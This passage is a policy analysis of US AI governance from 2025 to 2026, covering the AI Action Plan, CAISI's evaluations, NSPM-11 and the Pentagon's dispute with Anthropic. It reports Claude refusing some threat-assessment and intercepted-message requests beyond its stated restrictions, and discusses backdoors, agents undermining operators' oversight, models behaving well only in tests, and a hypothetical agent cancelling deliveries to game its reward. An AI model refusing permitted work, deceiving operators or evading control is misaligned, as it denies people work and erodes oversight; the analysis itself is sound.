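The tally uses the plan's thirty headed policy areas as its unit and classifies the text that introduces each area before its list of recommended actions. Many of the actions assign a task without giving a reason, so counting each one would mostly produce passages that mention no risk. An area can have more than one frame. The totals are not directly comparable with those for the threat assessments, which were counted by paragraph or bullet.

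| Frame | Innovation | Infrastructure | Diplomacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Regulation; open models; adoption by industry; scientific data; basic AI research; military adoption | Skilled workers for data centers and power | Exports to allies |
| Race and adversary | Protection of American AI companies | Building permits; chip factories | Enforcement of chip export controls; controls on chipmaking equipment |
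| Adversary | Deepfakes in court | Secure data centers; critical infrastructure; secure design | Chinese influence on international bodies; allies' export controls; tests of frontier models; biosecurity |
| Own-system hazard | Ideological bias; interpretability, control and robustness | | |
| Hazard, owner not stated | | Incident response | |
| None of these | Retraining workers; manufacturing; AI in science; evaluations; adoption by civilian agencies | Electric grid | |

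| | Innovation | Infrastructure | Diplomacy and security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy areas | 15 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Race | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Adversary | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Own-system hazard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard, owner not stated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None of these | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The race and adversary frames are tied in the tally. The race frame is strongest in the first pillar, where the danger is that regulation, cautious companies or a slow Pentagon will hold the country back. The other two pillars deal more with what hostile governments, hackers and terrorists might do. The tally leaves out the introduction and the short openings of the pillars, which are mostly about the race and give a much narrower picture of the plan.

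Several of the classifications are debatable. In the passage on international bodies, for example, the Action Plan objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. This counts as an adversary passage, but it could also be read as describing a race to set standards.

Two areas in the last row describe downsides of AI that the four frames don't cover. The White House expected data centers to strain the electric grid, and it recommended retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, although it promised in the introduction that AI would complement workers, not replace them.

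The plan does not describe dependence on AI suppliers as a security risk, but two passages come close. In one, the White House praised open models, which anyone can download, because startups can use them without depending on a single provider. In the other, it wanted the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The concern there is that many customers would want the same machines, not that a company would refuse to serve the military.

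The AI Action Plan describes two hazards from the United States' own AI systems. One is ideological bias. The White House wanted the government to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias", and Hegseth wanted much the same for the Pentagon six months later. The other hazard, the unpredictability of frontier models, is more relevant to AI safety.

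The plan also asked the Pentagon and ODNI to keep comparing how far the national security institutions of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI, a task Congress has not given the intelligence agencies. These comparisons would have to consider whether the United States is adopting AI too slowly, which the threat assessments do not warn about. The plan does not call for the comparisons to be published.

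### Four passages that do not fit a race

Four policy areas in the White House plan cover risks from AI or ways to identify them. The table lists the main actions, the agencies responsible and the stated reasons.

| Area | Actions | Agencies | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Research program; priority in a national research plan; contest to find faults in AI systems | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation; several others for the contest | Mainly military usefulness |
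| Evaluations | Guidelines for agencies' own tests; research on measurement; secure places to try out AI | NIST, including CAISI; Energy Department; National Science Foundation | Reliability and performance, especially in regulated industries |
| National security risks of frontier models | Tests for cyber and weapons risks; tests of foreign models; hiring of researchers | CAISI, with national security agencies | Defense against adversaries |
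| Incident response | AI in the standards and equipment of response teams; revised federal playbooks; sharing of information on vulnerabilities | NIST, including CAISI; Defense Department, Homeland Security and ODNI for information sharing | Safety of essential services |

#### Systems nobody fully understands

The White House plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It explains that technologists know in general how large language models work but often cannot say why a model produced a particular answer. This makes any given system's behavior hard to predict, which in turn makes AI hard to use in defense or wherever lives are at stake.

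The plan does not define the three research subjects in the heading, which address different parts of this problem. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, for instance by tracing which internal features led it to recommend a target. Control research develops ways to keep a system within limits and stop it when necessary. Robustness is the ability to keep working when inputs are unusual or deliberately designed to cause errors.

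A researcher worried about misalignment would agree with the first steps of this argument, because if nobody can explain why a model gave an answer, nobody can be sure what aim it was pursuing. The researcher might conclude that developers should delay some uses until they know more, while the White House concluded that research would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". The same research could serve both purposes, but the two arguments have different implications for what to do before it succeeds.

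The plan mentions neither misalignment nor loss of control. The only passage about a model's "alignment" concerns Chinese models that repeat Communist Party talking points.

#### Reliability and tests

In the passage on evaluations, the White House described tests as the way the AI industry measures performance and reliability, and suggested that regulators should eventually consider using them when applying existing law to AI. A hospital regulator might, for example, ask how often a diagnostic tool misses a tumor. This is a safety concern, but the White House named no specific harm, so the area counts as having no risk.

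The plan also lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk among the reasons sectors such as health care adopt AI slowly. Tests could help with both. Biden's national security adviser had made a similar argument for NSM-25, saying that officials adopt technology faster when they know whether it works.

#### American models as a preview

Of the plan's thirty introductions, only the one on frontier models explicitly identifies American AI as a source of danger. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It added that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

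By this reasoning, testing an American model also provides a kind of intelligence about foreign ones. The tally puts the passage in the adversary frame because the harm would come from people who use the models rather than from faults in the models themselves. As with AISI's tests under NSM-25, measuring a model's abilities would not show whether it would do harm without being asked.

The White House asked CAISI to check adversaries' AI used in the American economy for security vulnerabilities, foreign influence and "backdoors and other malicious behavior." A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a system misbehave, such as a phrase that causes a coding assistant to insert a flaw. An American model could also have one if a spy or dishonest employee had tampered with its training. The plan's recommendation on evaluating frontier systems is broad enough to include that possibility but does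 not mention it.

#### When systems fail

The AI Action Plan discusses preparing for failure only in its passage on incident response. The White House wanted to limit damage to critical services and infrastructure "if systems fail", but did not say whose systems might fail or attribute the failure to an enemy. The recommended steps mostly add AI to existing cybersecurity practice. Response teams would get standards and portable equipment suited to AI, and an agency's chief information security officer would have to consult its chief AI officer during an incident.

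### From AISI to CAISI

The plan assigned much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which had tested frontier models under Biden and was still within NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced the change on 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the plan's release.

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its headline. The stated reason for the change was that AI could greatly advance the economy and national security. The statement also promised to uphold national security standards and to keep them from limiting innovators. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, found this combination "somewhat contradictory". The two promises can coexist if testing is voluntary, but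 they conflict once a test shows that a company should delay a model.

CAISI's mandate kept much of the AI Safety Institute's work. According to NIST (2025), the center would be industry's main government contact for testing and for joint research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems but still write guidance and evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

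The Action Plan then gave CAISI a larger role on paper, naming it in eleven of the thirty policy areas. Besides the work on frontier models, research and incident response, CAISI was to help set standards for secure data centers, protect developers from theft and share warnings about attacks on AI. It would also help collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects, an unusual job for a standards body.

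The plan narrowed what the government means by AI risk in one respect. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. These topics mostly concern social harms, and the change did not rule out work on weapons, hacking and unreliable systems.

### Chinese models and American models

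CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models largely measure where China stands in the AI race. In November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still trailed the leading American models. The report also described the release as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector, as more Chinese companies developed models.

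In April 2026, the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another downloadable Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI calculated this figure by combining the results of many tests and comparing the best publicly released American and Chinese models over time. The size of the gap depends on which tests CAISI chose, because a model might be a year behind in mathematics but only a few months behind in programming. The comparison also leaves out models that companies or governments have not released.

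The center's work with American developers is more cooperative and much less visible. According to a NIST web page, Trump used the plan to assign CAISI to work with leading American companies. Its predecessor and the British AI Safety Institute had already jointly tested at least one model before its release. The center's later guidance on AI incidents draws on its experience of securely testing frontier models and their safeguards, so such testing continued in some form.

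| | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Downloads of open models, as with Kimi and DeepSeek | Voluntary agreements with developers for unreleased models |
| Questions in the plan | Censorship, party talking points, backdoors, foreign influence, progress in the race | Help with cyberattacks and weapons; security vulnerabilities |
| Publication | The plan recommends publishing some evaluations "as appropriate" | No similar recommendation for tests with developers |
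| Use in comparisons | The subject of the report | The standard that the Chinese model has to match |

The difference in publication begins in the plan itself. The White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and propaganda and publish the results where appropriate. It also told the center to test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but didn't mention publishing those results. There are practical reasons not to publish them, since a detailed report on how an American model helps with hacking would also help hackers, and developers may not share unreleased models if they expect bad publicity. But the concern about helping hackers also applies to downloadable Chinese models, which anyone can use for hacking once they are released.

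The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, in an article that La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Members of Congress had started asking in August why the center no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The missing reports do not show that CAISI stopped testing American models, because it could have kept the results private.

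In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test it built with the center. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes, such as how to synthesize a protein. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about thirty frontier models on the test. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67 percent.

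More worryingly, the models often identified a question as possibly dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. This is evidence of a weak safeguard across many models. Scale, not the government, reported the results, and FedScoop's account does not rank American models against Chinese ones.

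### Two readings of the plan

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed CAISI in June 2025 as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao thought the emphasis had moved "from safety to secure innovation". Both wrote before the Action Plan came out, but their disagreement also applies to the plan. Either the administration kept most of the government's safety work and described it differently, or it kept the work only as far as it helped to win the race.

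Supporters of MacKenzie's view can point to work that continued after the change of president and the center's change of name. The interagency task force on testing set up under NSM-25 continued and grew. Scale's partnership with the center dates from February 2025, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Scores should be harder to inflate because developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen.

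The best evidence for continuity came in October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for developers of frontier models. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that they cover incidents during training and testing in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' rules or human oversight. The practices follow an incident from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting. A developer should, for example:

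1. watch for unexpected activity by its agents
2. shut down the undesired behavior
3. confirm that it has contained the agents before they resume work
4. notify the government.

This is much closer to loss of control than anything in the plan, which treated incident response as limiting the damage when systems fail. NIST nevertheless presented the practices, which are voluntary, as progress on the plan's recommendation. The recommendation gave the agencies a reason to act, but the breaches by American agents that summer probably had more influence on what the practices covered.

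The plan's own reasons are the best support for Carvao's view. The White House justified research on AI control by its military value, and tests of American models by what they reveal about future adversaries. The NSA and two other federal cyber offices followed the second argument closely in a statement on AI and encryption issued on 2 December 2026. American companies had reported that their latest models had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies examined the matter with the companies and found no immediate, widespread threat. The danger they described was that cybercriminals and foreign adversaries would gain similar abilities, and they urged faster upgrades.

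That was a sensible response to a real danger, and a government concerned only with safety might have issued a similar statement. The reason given matters more for problems that don't help an adversary, such as a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. Knowing about this problem would tell the United States little about Chinese capabilities, but the model would still be dangerous for the Pentagon. The plan's military argument for control research therefore covers some of what the preview argument leaves out.

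The center's condition in late 2026 fits neither reading well. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article in La Nación. Its director was hired in April 2026 and fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been serving as acting director. An administration that considered testing essential to winning the race would presumably have funded more of it. Efforts to build research capacity fared better in at least one case. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation is setting up an operations center for its shared AI computing program, as the plan had recommended.

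The center has been renamed again. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A more important change may be that a White House office asked the center's staff to report to it informally, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. The center's budget and publications have not yet shown whether either prediction is right.

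Secrecy about the government's AI testing makes it harder to tell which of the two readings is right. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary testing framework Trump had ordered in June. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) noted that it had not released the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" alone. A published framework would show whether the government tests only for hacking ability or also for agents that ignore their instructions.

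Private auditors may take over part of the work. The leading AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors in the voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they agreed to do so by the end of 2026. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a translation of the Associated Press story, reports that Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked what role government testing would then play. CAISSI could check the auditors' work, since companies can limit what the auditors see. But the center also needs the companies' consent to test unreleased models, and the Action Plan gave it no power to compel them.

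## The 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies orders on AI, whereas the Action Plan mostly gave them recommendations. It is the first White House document from this period to treat an American AI company as a possible danger. It requires AI systems that people can steer and control, but does not use the word "safety".

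The orders apply to the "national security enterprise", which the White House defines as the Department of War, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. The opening section blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

### The four pillars

The White House groups its policy under four headings, which it calls pillars:

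- Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers and giving staff the most advanced models "without delay". DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, emphasized that agencies such as the FBI must build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies.
- Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. Agencies may build or customize their own systems when commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs.
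- Assurance means that the AI agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that agencies must test it, and that no outsider may be able to disable it.
- Accountability means that commanders and agency heads answer for how their people use AI. They may not use it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

The first and third pillars are in tension because tests take time. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says the White House assumes that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". Hegseth's January strategy had listed testing among the blockers to military AI, whereas Trump made it a requirement and told the Pentagon to bring its policies into line. But he also told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers", so an official could still argue that a particular test was unnecessary.

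Small Wars Journal also points out that the White House did not set up a dedicated body to enforce the accountability pillar. The phrase "human oversight" appears only once in the memorandum, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

### When the supplier is the danger

The memorandum's treatment of suppliers as a possible source of risk is clearest in its discussion of assurance. The White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on.

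A company could interfere with such a system in several ways. If an intelligence officer uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer could close the account or install an update that makes the model worse at the officer's work. It could also train the model to refuse certain requests, and the model could then refuse them without any further decision by the company.

The clause concerns what a company can do, whatever its intentions. A developer that promises never to cut off its service could still do so, and a contract only discourages it from breaking the promise. To remove that ability, the government would need its own copy of the model on its own machines, which the words "or other means" would allow.

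The memorandum's grammar leaves some doubt about whether a company could disable a system if the government approved, or could never do so. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* suggests the more lenient reading, since it bans disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

Even on that reading, a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would need permission to switch off or repair the government's copy, and the memorandum sets no time limit for an answer. The delay might be acceptable in wartime, because a sudden shutdown could also get people killed, but the government would then need staff who can recognize the flaw and act on the developer's warning.

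To support this rule, the White House also requires agencies to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

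Commentators have usually read the termination rule as aimed at companies that restrict how the government uses their models. The text is broader and does not mention usage restrictions. For example, a company that kept selling agencies tools for unlawful surveillance would also be acting against the pillars.

Buying from several vendors protects the government if one company refuses a task, but it helps less if they all adopt the same restriction. That could easily happen if the restriction comes from a technical concern they share.

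### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for months before Trump signed the memorandum. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

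The talks collapsed in February 2026. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department.

Anthropic argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that AI could make surveillance a much greater threat to privacy. It also told the courts that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

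The Pentagon argued that it needed predictable models, because a commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will do any lawful task. Defense officials had some evidence that Claude might not. According to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the conservative opinion site PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept its two restrictions. The refusals strengthen the Pentagon's argument because they went beyond the subjects of those restrictions.

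The Pentagon considered a model unreliable if it refused an order, whereas Anthropic considered it unreliable if it obeyed an order and hit the wrong target. Anthropic's argument about weapons therefore belongs to the own-system hazard frame and the Pentagon's to the supplier frame, although both concern the same restriction on the same model. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure", which either side could cite in support of its position.

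Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (August 2026) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
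| Main reason | The government wanted to punish criticism | Claude's restrictions could stop it from doing authorized work |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But under the broader law, he wrote, a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

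Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In the majority's view, being open about a restriction does not remove the risk. Her point matters beyond this case because a buyer can plan around a restriction only if it knows about it.

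Neither ruling settled whether Claude could safely choose targets. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the appeals court delayed the effect of its decision.

The designation covers only the Pentagon's systems and contractors. Klare reports that many federal agencies still use Claude in some way. Small Wars Journal describes Anthropic's engineers working with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the Department has depended on help from a company that another part has called a danger.

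### The tally

The table counts paragraphs that mention AI. It covers the four paragraphs of the opening section and the lettered paragraphs of sections 2 to 5. The figures for NSM-25 come from its policy paragraphs.

| | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs that mention AI | 35 | 23 |
| Adversary | 4 | 4 |
| Race | 13 | 7 |
| Own-system hazard | 2 | 1 |
| Supplier | 0 | 3 |
| Hazard, owner not stated | 10 | 0 |
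| No risk named | 13 | 13 |

The largest change from NSM-25 is the loss of hazards not tied to a particular party. Many of these were general warnings about misuse and accidents involving frontier models, wherever the models were running. The 2026 memorandum is about AI that the government uses, so such warnings are less relevant to it.

Only one passage in NSPM-11, the accountability pillar, covers risks from the government's own AI systems. It bans censorship, biased systems and unlawful surveillance. Four other paragraphs call for controllable systems, risk management or testing without naming any harm, and counting them would raise the total to five. Three passages are counted as covering risks from suppliers, but one of these is doubtful. It promises a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", and an enemy could sever it as easily as a vendor could.

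The table's count omits the rule on terminating contracts because the rule never mentions AI. But that rule is probably the memorandum's strongest expression of the supplier frame.

The fact sheet says NSM-25 "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". NSM-25 has no passage on suppliers, which supports the charge that the Biden White House overlooked the problem but does not show that NSM-25 caused it.

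### Four requirements for AI systems

The memorandum covers hazards best in four definitions. The examples in the table are invented and involve an AI agent that schedules ammunition deliveries.

| Quality | Definition | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | On an ordinary day, the agent sends a truck to the wrong depot |
| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | When an enemy jams the satellite link, the agent's plans become useless |
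| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | The agent cancels difficult deliveries because its training rewarded a low number of late ones |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system and take corrective action | Officers cannot see the cancellations or reverse them |

The third failure is a case of misalignment, and together with the fourth it would be at least a partial loss of control. The four requirements apply more broadly than Directive 3000.09, covering all the AI that agencies adopt, including planning tools and chatbots.

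However, the definition of steerability does not specify whose objectives count. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a Claude model that refused to analyze an intercepted message may have been following its developer's aims perfectly. An official and an Anthropic engineer could therefore disagree about whether it was well steered.

The White House also told agencies to "prioritize" research on the four qualities, even though the assurance pillar requires the AI they adopt to already be "designed to be" steerable and controllable. Nobody can yet fully guarantee that a frontier model is steerable and controllable, and a year earlier the White House had called the inner workings of such models poorly understood. Under the "designed to be" wording, an agency could satisfy the pillar by showing that the designers had tried.

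The order on research has no deadline. Its stated purposes are to meet mission requirements, including constitutional protections, and to maintain the national security agencies' leadership in the field, so even this order partly frames AI as a race.

### "Safety" and "incident response"

The word "safety" does not appear in the memorandum. The full title of NSM-25, according to AGORA, includes "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence".

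The four qualities cover much of what NSM-25 called safety, but not malicious use by outsiders. A chatbot that helped a terrorist make a nerve agent could be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and still be very dangerous. Despite the omission, officials still use the word "safety". Pentagon guidance of 31 August requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The article does not connect that guidance with NSPM-11.

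NSPM-11 uses the term "AI incident response" only once, in its list of definitions. No clause orders anyone to prepare for, detect or report an incident. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or officials may have planned to use the term in the classified annex.

The definition would have had a gap in any case. It covers "performance degradation", data loss and data spillage, whether from malfunctions or attacks. It might not cover an AI agent that broke into an outside network without instructions, because such an agent could still be performing well.

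### Foreign AI as a target, American AI as an asset

Section 4 of the memorandum treats foreign and American AI differently. The DNI must prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten American security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". This requirement isn't limited to hostile countries, so it could cover an ally's regulations if officials thought those regulations put American companies at a disadvantage.

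To protect American AI, the DNI, the NSA, and the Secretaries of War and Energy must offer help to "willing" companies. They may share threat intelligence, vet employees, strengthen data center security, and join red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The memorandum singles out malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

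| | Foreign AI | American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Collect and analyze intelligence | Help to secure the technology |
| Consent | Not needed | Companies choose whether to take part |
| Who receives the findings | Allies, where appropriate | The memorandum does not say |
| Deadline | None | 120 days |

This division follows the legal limits on spying on American companies, so any administration would probably have drawn a similar one, but it still affects what the agencies learn. A joint red-team exercise could reveal that an American model deceives its operators, but the White House did not tell the agencies to look for such deception or report it to Congress.

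### Testing models before release

Three days earlier, on 2 June, the White House had issued a more general order on frontier models, which created voluntary cyber tests under the NSA. Klare connects the order with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in existing code. Anthropic and the government first tried to restrict access to it, but experts soon concluded that other companies, including Chinese ones, already had models with similar abilities or were close to having them. The order therefore also calls for a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find and repair software flaws together.

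In its fact sheet on NSPM-11, the White House described the June order as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. The fact sheet did not mention model testing, which most outside readers considered the order's main feature. *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) presents the order and the memorandum as a "dual-track AI strategy" that combines security with rapid innovation.

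NSPM-11 covers only the AI that national security agencies adopt, so it does not close the gap the order leaves around models that companies keep for their own use.

### NSM-25 and NSPM-11 compared

Trump's memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework of banned and high-impact uses.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Officials hesitate without clear rules | Bureaucracy slows adoption; agencies depend on single vendors |
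| Tests of frontier models | AISI to seek voluntary tests of at least two; other agencies test for weapons and hacking risks | None; the June order covers hacking |
| Autonomous malicious behavior | AISI to test for it | Not mentioned |
| Government's own AI | Nine banned uses; safeguards for seven high-impact ones | Three banned purposes; a governance policy to follow |
| Exceptions | Safeguards waived for up to a year, with a report in three days | Contracts kept for up to a year, with a report in 30 days |
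| Suppliers | No passage on dependence | No company may disable a system; contracts with offenders end |
| Foreign AI | Review whether intelligence priorities cover threats to American AI | Priority for intelligence on foreign AI |
| American developers | Protection from foreign spies | Partnerships with willing companies |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Directive updated in 90 days, then reviewed yearly |
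| Nuclear decisions | People must stay involved | Not mentioned |
| Other countries | Strategy for international rules | Strategy for sharing findings on foreign AI with allies |
| Longest deadline | 540 days | 120 days |

The row on exceptions shows how priorities changed. Biden required officials to justify using AI without a safeguard, while Trump required them to justify keeping a company that did not accept his policies.

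Some losses are smaller than they appear in the table. CAISI still tests models under its own agreements with developers, and the December 2024 law on nuclear decisions remains US policy regardless of what the memorandum omits.

### Which documents have appeared

NSPM-11 has eleven deadlines. Four fell on 3 September 2026 and seven on 3 October.

| Due | Task | Would outsiders see the result? |
|---|---|---|
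| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 | Probably; the Pentagon published earlier versions |
| 3 September | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Possibly |
| 3 September | Classified annex | No |
| 3 September | Plan for computing power, including an AI test range | Possibly |
| 3 October | Faster buying from several vendors | Partly, through contracts |
| 3 October | Security partnerships with companies | If the companies announce them |
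| 3 October | Shared data and models | Unlikely |
| 3 October | Reserve of outside AI experts | Probably, once recruiting begins |
| 3 October | Training curriculum | Possibly |
| 3 October | Strategy for AI risk management | After White House review |
| 3 October | Standard testing methods | After review, "where appropriate" |

The directive is the clearest case, because no revision had become public by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The paper also proposes that the Pentagon classify the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right, which would extend the directive to some tools it does not now cover.

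The Pentagon meanwhile moved ahead with the organization that will use autonomous weapons. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Hegseth's memorandum of 30 September let a small office immediately start shaping investment and testing priorities. On 30 November, its leaders set 7 January 2027 as the date for nominating a commander, and wrote that if Congress passed no legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent's list of their target dates does not include a revised directive.

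Outsiders may not know whether most of the other tasks are finished or overdue. The two that matter most for hazards, the risk management strategy and the testing methods, only had to reach White House reviewers by October. Until they are published, nobody outside the government can tell how an agency is supposed to show that a model is steerable.

### How experts judged it

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an article by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives the memorandum qualified approval. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the government depends on frontier models that it did not design, cannot replicate and "cannot easily walk away" from, so it uses contracts, tests and competition among vendors to gain some control. He thinks that the memorandum settles who controls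 a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to decide that.

Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, sees "more continuity than change" from NSM-25. That fits the rules on commanders' responsibility and on testing the agencies' own systems. It fits less well elsewhere, since NSPM-11 does not replace the tests of frontier models for weapons and autonomy. Horowitz is more worried about trust, because a promise to hold officials accountable depends on officials who accept checks on their power, and he doubts that this White House does. He also asks what the country gains by depriving itself of Anthropic's talent and technology.

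Both men want Congress to watch closely, which may now be harder. On 20 November, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If a committee asked an AI company about a failed military system, the White House could decide what the committee may see.

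EPIC is much more critical, objecting that agencies get little guidance on protecting rights. It also objects that the White House refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the law also protects other US persons, such as permanent residents. That wording is careless at best, but it does not remove anyone's rights, because the memorandum also requires agencies to follow the Constitution and existing law. EPIC's complaint about the lack of guidance is stronger. Trump abolished the old framework immediately and gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy, so the detailed safeguards disappeared before anything replaced them.

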